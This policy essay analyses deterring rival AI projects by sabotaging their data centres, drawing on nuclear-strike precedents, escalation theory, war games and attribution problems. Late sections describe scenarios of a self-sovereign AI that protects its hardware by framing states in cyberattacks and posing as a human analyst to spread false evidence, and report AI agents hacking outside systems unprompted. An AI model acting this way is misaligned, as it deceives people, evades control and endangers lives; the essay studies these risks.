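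The Emirates began considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to the headline of the September Tom's Hardware report. Digging adds years to construction, so burying a data centre seems more likely to protect the next generation of AI than the current one.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedents. In all three of the best-known cases, people still argue about the length of the delay.

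Abecassis notes in the essay for MIRI that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached at Iran's Natanz plant. Officials in the Obama administration told David Sanger of the *New York Times* that the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, found little sign of a lasting effect, since Iran had kept enriching uranium and soon replaced the broken machines. By the end of 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when Stuxnet struck. Negotiations and sanctions later led Iran to restrain its nuclear programme.

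Abecassis expects a similar attack on AI chips to do no better. Organisations use different hardware, so one piece of malware is unlikely to reach all of it, and operators can switch machines off once they notice the damage. Corrupting the model is also difficult, because developers watch its performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* adds that a cyberattack usually reveals the weakness it exploited, which the victim then fixes. A state may have only a few good opportunities to attack before its rival disconnects its most important systems from outside networks.

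Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Ten years later Iraq still had no bomb, which defenders of the strike count as success. But the reactor was under international inspection and French technicians worked there, so it is unclear how soon Iraq could have used it to make a weapon, and there is no agreed figure for how long the strike delayed one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret one. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Experts have questioned Hamza's reliability, but few dispute that the programme expanded. It ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors dismantled what they found.

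In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the Fordow enrichment plant deep under a mountain. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Outsiders therefore struggled to judge whether Iran was trying harder to build a weapon or had given up.

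The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so nobody will learn how long the first strikes alone would have held the programme back. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite Iran as a model for MAIM, described the American effort as "ongoing". The description is accurate, and it suggests that a state that uses force to stop a rival's project may have to keep using it.

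AI chips are harder for most countries to replace than centrifuges, which helps an attacker. Iran could build its own centrifuges, while almost no country can make advanced AI chips. Knowledge survives an attack in both cases, but a violator that knows how to train an AI system may be unable to do so for a long time if it can't buy new chips.

### Which violators could be stopped

The violator's access to new chips therefore matters more than how well it protects its buildings. The following estimates are rough judgements that combine the modelled delays with the precedents, and they assume that someone is willing to attack.

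| Violator | Likely effect of an attack on its compute |
|---|---|
| A company or small state with one known site and no source of new chips | Stops the project for as long as other countries withhold chips, possibly many years |
| A middle power with several sites and imported chips | Probably stops it for years, if exporters cooperate and the attacker finds most of the sites |
| China | Delays it by perhaps one to three years if the attack also hits chip production, and by less if it hits only data centres |
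| The United States | Delays it by a similar period at most, but China would struggle to carry out such an attack |
| Any state that has finished training the system | Little effect, because copies can run elsewhere |

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* judges a preemptive Chinese strike on American compute almost infeasible, since China would have to hit many more targets than the U.S. would, with forces less able to fight far from home. China would also damage its own supply, because its developers still depend heavily on Nvidia chips, which come from the same factories in Taiwan that supply the U.S. This is a serious problem for MAIM, in which China is the state that most needs to deter a rival.

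A compute agreement could make attacks more effective by slowing the replacement of chips. If the parties allowed a country to add only a tenth of its original stock each year, it would need nine years to recover from an attack that destroyed 90 per cent. This limit works against a violator that buys its chips abroad, but a great power could seize the chip factories on its own territory and expel the inspectors. Other states would then have to attack the factories as well.

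## Would an attack stay limited?

Attacking a great power's chip factories as well as its data centres would delay its AI project for longer, but it would look much more like the start of a war. Even if the attacker chooses a small target and announces that it wants nothing else, the victim decides whether the conflict escalates.

### Weapons, cities and data centres

In the 1950s much of the American nuclear force consisted of bombers parked on a few airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed most of them. Both sides therefore had a reason to strike first. The Soviet Union would face less retaliation if it destroyed the bombers on the ground, and the United States, if it expected an attack, would want to use them before losing them. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, because each side might strike just because it feared the other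 was about to. Submarines and reinforced silos removed much of that fear, which improved crisis stability.

Deliberately vulnerable AI projects seem to bring the problem back. Mazarr accepts that both superpowers explored weapons suited to a first strike, but says their political leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. An attack on an unprotected data centre, however, might achieve its aim.

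A data centre can't retaliate, however. Destroying a training cluster leaves its owner's missiles and submarines as dangerous as before, so the attacker doesn't gain the protection it would get from destroying a bomber. An owner that fears an attack can't fire the cluster before losing it, though it might rush an unfinished model into service. In these respects a data centre is more like a city than a weapon. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed while both countries kept their missiles safe, and MAIM's proponents want data centres left exposed too.

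A data centre is no longer comparable to a city once armed forces depend on it. If AI running there picks targets or guides missile defences, an attack weakens the victim's ability to respond, and its generals have to consider whether more attacks are coming. The comparison also fails when a government believes its rival is weeks away from AI that can find submarines, because it will see the data centre as a weapon under construction.

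How soon that happens depends on what AI does to nuclear forces. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts MAIM with Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective. Submarines and mobile missiles would then stay hidden, and an AI lead would threaten them less. If Geist is right, critics and supporters of MAIM have little to disagree about here, because exposed data centres would not endanger either side's ability to retaliate. They have a real disagreement if AI can undo that ability, or if governments come to believe it can.

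Vulnerable data centres also give countries a reason to attack first that is unrelated to nuclear retaliation. When two countries are racing to develop AI, the one that wrecks the other's chips takes the lead, at least until the victim does the same. To prevent a counterattack, the attacker might also disable the cyber units, drones or missiles that the victim would use. An attack on these ordinary military forces is hard to present as enforcement of a limit on AI.

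### A closing window

A government that suspects a rival would usually do better to wait and learn more, but its chance of stopping the project may fall while it waits. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can prevent the attack. The developer therefore has a reason to work faster, and its rival has a reason to attack before learning more.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign project is a bid for dominance, which would do the government 100 units of harm. An attack today has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, but it also risks a wider war, which adds 10 units of expected harm whether or not the suspicion is correct. Compared with doing nothing, attacking now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 14 units.

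If the government waits a month, it will learn whether the project is harmless and can leave it alone if so. But if an attack then has only a 40 per cent chance of working, waiting is worth 0.3 × (0.4 × 100 − 10), or 9. The government does better by attacking at once, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. It should wait only if an attack next month would have more than about a 57 per cent chance of working.

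Waiting can be the better choice if the red line is set earlier, for example with a low cap on chips, because the government then has more time before an attack stops being useful. It can also be better if the government fears war more. If the expected harm from war is 20, attacking now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6. However, a government that is less likely to attack an innocent project for this reason is also less likely to carry out its threat against a guilty one.

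A month's delay might not settle the question, and a government that is still unsure afterward faces the same choice with worse odds.

### The hair-trigger argument

Mazarr and his RAND co-authors, Rehman and Mueller, saw the same danger because it is hard to know when a rival's project has become critical. They wrote that each side would study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that misperception could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". False alarms would probably outnumber real breaches, and in those conditions they would be much more dangerous than they are for a government that responds to bad news by improving its defences.

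Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for the fear and the misreading, and expect both with or without MAIM. They have a point, because the long period that Kreps and colleagues warn about, described earlier, in which governments can only guess at each other's progress, would be tense under any policy.

But the reply doesn't settle whether MAIM makes war more or less likely. A policy of sabotage may discourage countries from racing. It also gives armed forces plans, targets and permission to attack, so a race that happens anyway is more likely to end in sabotage. The invented figures below show how these effects could offset each other.

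| | No policy of sabotage | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an all-out race | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a race leads to an attack | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that an attack leads to a wider war | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a wider war | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Here MAIM halves the chance of a race and makes each attack easier to contain, but the overall risk of a wider war is unchanged. If MAIM raised the chance of an attack to only 20 per cent, that risk would fall to 1.6 per cent. If MAIM caused mistaken attacks when nobody was racing, the risk would rise. A 5 per cent chance of such an attack would bring the total in the MAIM column to 3 per cent.

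Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that critics should compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race, not with peace. But preparing for sabotage could be harmful even if sabotage is the default, as the critics argue. Declared escalation ladders and inspections address part of the problem, but governments would have to set them up before the first crisis, and rivals could adopt the inspections without the threats.

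### How a small attack could grow

American nuclear policy makes it hard for an attacker to predict the response. Under the 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The review's examples were attacks on civilian populations, infrastructure, nuclear forces, and the systems that command those forces or warn of an attack. President Biden's 2022 review kept a narrower version of this policy.

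Spoiling one training run would almost certainly fall short of that standard. Blacking out several states to stop the data centres in them might meet it, and Chinese planners could not be sure where the threshold lay. Wildeford and Delaney think this uncertainty could deter China from sabotage altogether. If so, American nuclear weapons would prevent a war over data centres, but they would do so by removing the credibility of China's threat of sabotage, which MAIM depends on. A country can't rely on fear of escalation to keep attacks rare and also expect its rival to take the threat of attack seriously.

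Whether an attack stays limited depends largely on what else the data centre hosts. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres interrupted banking and payments as well as computing. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. An attacker that wants to stop one developer may be unable to find out beforehand which hospitals or military units rent servers in the same data centre, and may learn only from the victim's reaction.

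CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, proposes that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. The options include strikes on data centres, possibly before China has AGI. A French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

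*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, calls the proposal an attack on civilian infrastructure over a technology that did not yet exist. It also quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned of a hot war between two nuclear powers. The commentary is not a statement of Chinese policy, but a government that had just lost a data centre would probably make the same complaint.

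Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it has little hope of competing. Russia also has few large AI data centres to lose, so threatening to destroy them would not deter it much. The United States would have to threaten something else, such as Russian power stations or military bases, which would turn a dispute over AI into a broader conflict with a country that has thousands of nuclear warheads. Russia could also provoke a war between the United States and China and stay out of it.

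Sabotage might also begin during a war that started for other reasons. Delaney expects that attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. The attacker might then expect little extra punishment for hitting a data centre, and the victim would have even less reason to believe that the attacker's aim was limited.

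Some attacks on nuclear powers have stayed limited. In May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, Pakistan retaliated, and the two agreed to a ceasefire after four days. The following month Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a strike on a nuclear power's territory doesn't automatically lead to catastrophe. But India was not trying to stop Pakistan from gaining something that Pakistan considered decisive, and Russia was already fighting a full-scale war.

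### Misread signals

A mistake early in a crisis can make every later step look justified. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* by Biddle (2026) retells a CNN report about an incident that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. This was false, but American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

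The incident is relevant because one bad report set military preparations in motion, although no data centre was involved and the title probably overstates how close the two countries came to war. A government searching for hidden chips would also need analysts to combine satellite images, power readings and shipping records, and they would be tempted to give much of that work to AI. An error in the AI's summary could reach a head of state as a finding that a rival is trying to build superintelligence.

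CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes related fears among strategists. Defence planners may rely on AI recommendations that they can't examine, and autonomous weapons may act too fast for anyone to intervene, a scenario some writers call a "flash war". AI could also cause inadvertent escalation just by changing how governments see the balance of power.

A direct line between the two governments might catch some mistakes. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 with Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other. The channel can't enforce anything, but Washington could use it to ask about a suspicious site before acting, or an attacker could use it to explain that it had hit one building and would stop there. That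 explanation would help only if the victim believed it while its data centre was still offline.

### Do cyberattacks escalate?

MAIM's proponents place cyberattacks low on their escalation ladder because they expect cyberattacks to provoke less retaliation. Past cases mostly support this. Iran blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet but did not start a war over the damage. Over the next few years, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

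Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, and Shawn Lonergan examined the wider record of cyber operations in their 2023 book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* and concluded that these operations rarely lead to war. The effects are usually limited, and a victim often can't respond in kind quickly because breaking into a particular system takes time. Secrecy also lets both governments avoid a public confrontation.

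Public attitudes may also help keep an attack limited. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Kreps and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. Schneider had earlier found that players in war games run by the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 were also reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force.

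All this evidence comes from attacks that did modest damage, or from people responding to imaginary ones. None of the real attacks threatened a great power's lead in a technology it thought would decide its future. At least one cyberattack has also drawn an armed response. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, and Israel said it had already blocked the cyberattack.

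The evidence that an attack would stay limited is therefore strongest for the attacks that achieve the least. Spoiling a training run may set the developer back a few weeks without causing a crisis. To hold back a great power for years, an attacker would have to spoil runs repeatedly or move on to chip factories and power supplies. The victim would then have more reason to retaliate and less reason to think that the attacks would end.

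In her 2025 essay, Lonergan draws another lesson from cyberspace, where great powers have struggled to deter hostile activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific circumstances. By analogy, a threat against one clearly described use of AI should work better than a threat against AI development, because nobody can say exactly when a rival's development has gone too far. Lonergan allows that threats to data centres, their energy supply or their access to chips might influence a rival's decisions.

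She also stresses that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance, because a state will not comply if it expects punishment anyway. Automation could weaken that reassurance. If AI agents carried out the sabotage, they might do most of the damage before the victim could give in, or continue after the attacker ordered them to stop. Lonergan leaves the question of what triggers escalation when AI is involved to future research.

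### What happens in exercises

No state has yet attacked another's data centre to stop an AI project, so researchers have turned to exercises. RAND ran its Two Moonshots war game six times. Participants advised the American president under a simulated national security adviser. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said its own system had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and it asked the government for support.

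Participants who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups had to judge technical claims that they could not easily check. The exercise suggests that the closing window can affect people even when nobody has attacked, because a belief about timing was enough to make some participants want to skip steps that might catch a mistake.

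RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which ran four times, began with a global cyberattack whose source the government could not identify. About a week later in game time, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A president who had retaliated against a foreign state before then would have attacked the wrong party.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game with players on both sides of the race. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represent governments and AI companies, usually including the United States and China, competing to develop radically transformative AI. They can spend resources on research and safety, spy on one another, make agreements and use force.

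Races in the game often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players often used cyber operations, especially for spying. Fighting before the final stage was mostly over Taiwan. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but didn't stop it, and they made relations less stable. Players found it difficult to reach agreements to slow down, and they often deceived one another about keeping them.

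The three lead facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a good outcome usually needs an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. That supports the case for reassurance, since a losing side that expects to survive has less reason to fight. But the findings are the facilitators' reflections, which an independent expert collected in a structured way, so "often" is a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

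A game's rules and moderators also shape what happens in it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team chose to cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator, rather than a player, announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

Exercises of this size can reveal a sequence of events that planners overlooked, or show which beliefs push people towards force. They can't measure how likely a war is. If six independent runs all ended peacefully, the chance of war in each could still be as high as 39 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. With 43 peaceful runs the upper limit would fall to about 7 per cent, but only if the real world worked like the game. The players also know that nobody will die, which may make them more reckless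 than real leaders, and they rarely have a real leader's secret intelligence or political enemies.

Senior participants reduce some of these problems. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, took part in a secret war game called Proud Prophet, which used real American war plans. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, the American side used a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, the Soviet side treated them as an attack and responded on a much larger scale, and the game ended with half a billion people dead. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise about Taiwan in which members of Congress faced a smaller version of the problem, deciding how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. An exercise on data centres would be more informative if Chinese officials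 also took part, since the American players in Proud Prophet were wrong about how the other side would interpret a limited attack.

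## Does it matter who broke the rule and who attacked?

A limited attack is easier to misread when the victim doesn't know who carried it out. In a dispute over compute, governments may need to identify both who is behind a forbidden training run and who sabotaged it. The evidence is usually better for the training run, because a data centre has an address, an owner and an electricity bill, while a hacker may leave only traces that someone else could have forged.

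### Who is behind a forbidden training run?

Suppose inspectors find a forbidden run in a Malaysian data centre. An American company owns the building, and the customer is a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent. The Chinese government may have ordered the run, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

The US government regulates this kind of arrangement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule of November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round American chip restrictions. Earlier restrictions dealt with who received the chips, and a company that rents computing power never receives any. In May, for example, the bureau reminded exporters that chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

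The bureau gave no figure for how much computing power restricted users rent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). But it gave data centres that already supply these users 90 days to get a licence, which implies it thought some such data centres existed.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence.

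Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, at one site or across linked sites. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, 760 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 days, but would take more than four years to reach 10^26. A customer below the American threshold could therefore still break a strict treaty. The customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each.

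Bombing the data centre in Malaysia would mostly hurt people who had not broken the rule. The customer would lose its work, but the American owner would lose the building and the chips. In the first deterrence formula, the loss L would fall on the owner, so it would no longer discourage the violator. In the stronger of the two example threats, a breach was worth about 10 less than complying, but without L it is worth only about 1 less.

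Rented computing power is also easy to switch off without an attack if the owner cooperates. The owner can cancel the contract, and the Malaysian government can order it to do so. Force would be hard to justify unless both refused, and by refusing they would become partly responsible. The American rule is similar but has milder penalties. Data centres must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and the US government may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

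Blaming the Chinese government would take more evidence. Under general international law, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its control, but not for the conduct of every group it supports. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed and financed rebels in Nicaragua, but declined to hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a government that subsidised an AI company would not automatically be responsible for the company's secret training run.

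A compute agreement could set a stricter rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. A similar clause would give governments a strong reason to supervise their AI companies, and no government could excuse a breach by saying a company had acted alone. The agreement would also need to specify which state is responsible for a company that rents computing power abroad. The MIRI draft makes each government find the clusters on its own territory, while the American rule depends on who owns the customer. Applying both tests would leave fewer gaps, though two governments might then blame each other.

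Legal responsibility would not make it fair to bomb a country over a project its leaders knew nothing about. A government's response when told about the project is better evidence of its intentions than its legal responsibility. It can open the building, hand over the records and stop the run. A government that had secretly backed the project could do the same and blame the company, but that excuse is less believable for a large site, because officials would usually know who had asked for so much electricity.

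### Can anonymous sabotage deter?

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and argue that AI sabotage lacks it. An attacker's AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. If a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator carried out the attack, there might be nobody to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preemption does not need attribution.

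The reply is sound as far as denial goes. The saboteur knows whose project it is attacking, and only the developer has to guess who is responsible. But the developer can judge the risk to its project without knowing which rival to fear. If three rivals each have a 40 per cent chance of ruining the project, and their attempts are independent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of surviving all three.

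Anonymity can also make the threat more believable, because it protects the saboteur from retaliation. In the earlier example of a closing window, an attack prevented 24 units of expected harm. Suppose the only downside is that retaliation would do the attacker 50 units of harm. The attacker would hold back if the victim were certain to identify it, but would go ahead if the victim had only a one-in-five chance, since the expected harm from retaliation would then be 10 units. Anonymity also makes mistaken attacks more likely, and in that example the project was probably harmless.

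Punishment is different, because a company whose data centre burns down can't connect the fire with its breach unless someone tells it why the fire happened. Sanctions don't have this problem, because the government that imposes them announces them. A state could warn that violators will suffer unexplained accidents, but it would be the obvious suspect after the first one.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning because large training runs often go wrong without sabotage. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Most such faults cause little delay, but even a serious failure may have an ordinary cause.

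Suppose one in five major project stages fails for ordinary reasons, and sabotage raises this to three in five. A developer who starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of sabotage should raise it to 25 per cent after one failure, 50 per cent after two and 75 per cent after three. If each stage takes two months, the developer needs six months to become fairly confident that someone is interfering. During that time, the sabotage slows the project but does little to persuade the developer to stop.

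This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want states to use increasingly serious sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort" with a project. For that to work, the developer has to know who objects, what it should stop doing, and who will end the attacks if it does. The saboteur could explain this privately, so that the developer's government would not have to respond in public, but the saboteur would still lose much of the protection of anonymity. The forms of MAIM that rely on signals and bargaining therefore need attribution, even if the simplest form does not.

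Conversely, a government can mistake a real accident for sabotage. In September 2025, a battery fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took 647 government systems offline. A government that expected sabotage from its rivals might have blamed them before the fire investigators finished their work.

### How long it takes to name an attacker

Governments have occasionally blamed another state for a destructive cyberattack within weeks, but it can take months or years.

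| Attack | Public attribution | Time taken | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | The FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 | 25 days | The FBI said it had enough information to reach a conclusion |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military in February 2018 | 7½ months | Britain said "almost certainly" |
| Winter Olympics in South Korea, February 2018 | The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 | 2 years and 8 months | High enough for criminal charges |

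The FBI quickly blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, but it released little of its evidence, and several private security experts doubted the conclusion. The *New York Times* later reported that American spies had already been inside North Korean networks before the attack. They would probably have needed longer to identify an attacker from a country whose networks they had not penetrated.

Governments also often reach a view in private sooner than the public dates suggest. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine. The public announcement came three months later. A government can act on a private conclusion, but it will struggle to convince allies, or a treaty council, if it won't show them its evidence.

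At the Olympics, the attackers planted clues that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery about a month later, but a month is a long time in a crisis between nuclear powers.

Other states can usually ask for a cluster to be switched off before they know who rented it, and need to identify the violator only before punishing it. If they had to identify the violator before they did anything, a delay like the one after NotPetya could undo an agreement. In the earlier example with a breakout time of a year, they had a 69 per cent chance of noticing a breach in time to respond. If identifying the violator took another seven and a half months, that chance would fall to 31 per cent.

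### When a third party wants a war

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two others. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* traces the idea to the Cold War, when strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and many strategists consider one unlikely.

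Cyberattacks may make the deception easier. In a "double-sided" operation, the third party attacks both countries and makes each believe the other was responsible. The Modern War Institute argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival and are less likely to insist on careful attribution. Even a crude falsehood can have some effect. In 2016, a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel publicly that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

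Delaney worries, for example, that Russia could set the United States and China against each other. Under a compute agreement, a third party could also do this by faking a breach instead of an attack. It could plant shipping records or send inspectors a false tip about a hidden data centre. A fake breach is easier to expose than a forged cyberattack because inspectors can visit the building and find no chips, but this only prevents a mistaken attack if the government waits for the inspection.

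*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems that act as the third party themselves. A self-sovereign AI is one that can pay for its own computing power and keep itself running without people. It would be much harder to shut down than an AI on a laboratory's own computers. Panda thinks the first plausible example is probably getting closer.

In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear-armed states are competing to regulate AI and compute, and their efforts begin to threaten the hardware that an AI depends on. The AI launches a cyberattack on one state and frames the other, to distract both with a crisis. In another scenario, an AI poses online as a human analyst of one country's missile forces and builds a record of accurate work. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that warheads have moved, and the rival's intelligence service believes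 it. An AI posing as an analyst who specialises in finding data centres could use the same trick.

For these scenarios to happen, the AI would have to earn money, avoid detection and predict how governments would react, and a nuclear war might destroy the chips and power stations it needed. But Panda argues that the AI could cause a war without wanting one, because it might only want more computing power and misjudge how far the crisis would go. Even if a government discovered that an AI was involved, it might believe that its rival controlled the AI.

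During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems although nobody had told them to attack real targets. *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) reports this of one company's models. Tracing such an intrusion to a data centre would show where the agents had been running, but not that the government there had ordered the attack, or even that the company had wanted it.

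This makes it harder to blame a state fairly and easier for a guilty state to escape blame. A government that had ordered sabotage could claim that a company's test had gone wrong. The best evidence would be the company's records of its instructions to the agents, but a government that feared punishment might forbid the company to share them. The victim can reasonably demand that the government stop the agents, preserve those records and make the company pay for the damage. If the government refused, that would be stronger evidence against it than the location of the computers.

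### Writing attribution into an agreement

The MIRI draft requires members to publicly explain any use of force, which would also help with attribution. If members extended this rule to every act of sabotage, nobody could present an unclaimed attack as enforcement, and members could investigate it together as a crime or an accident. Some states would still sabotage in secret, but they would be breaking the agreement themselves.

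A hotline can help before anyone has proof. The new AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing could let the victim of an unexplained failure ask about it privately and share technical evidence. The other government might lie, but it could offer help that a guilty government would be reluctant to give. The channel would need a reliable way to confirm who sent each message, because an AI could forge messages between two governments, a scenario Panda also imagines.

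Joint investigations are slower. After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, experts from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden took eight weeks to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. China took no part in the investigation and did not endorse the result. An inquiry into a damaged Chinese or American data centre would need investigators from both countries, and perhaps a neutral chair. The investigators could work faster if the agreement already required operators to keep secure copies of their logs.

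The effort to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria shows why a suspect's allies should not control the investigators. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to name those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's organisation name the culprits. Its investigators need "reasonable grounds" to blame someone, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Their first report, in April 2020, covered attacks from March 2017.

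The vetoes in the MIRI draft's Executive Council would create the same weakness. The United States and China might let investigators publish their findings without a Council vote if the Council still decided how to respond. A published finding would not stop a great power, but it would make it harder for that power to present itself as the victim.

An agreement could also set different standards of evidence for different responses:

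| Response | What other states should establish first |
|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Where the suspicious activity is |
| Inspect the cluster or have it switched off | Which government and which operator control the site |
| Cut a company off from chips and rented computing power | That the company, or one it owns, broke the limit |
| Impose sanctions on a state | That it ordered the breach, or knew about it and failed to act |
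| Attack assets elsewhere in that state | That it ordered the breach, with the evidence open to other members |

With standards like these, the parties could stop a dangerous run while still arguing about who was to blame. The standards would also protect the American owner in the Malaysian example, and a Chinese government that knew nothing about the run, from punishment for the customer's actions.
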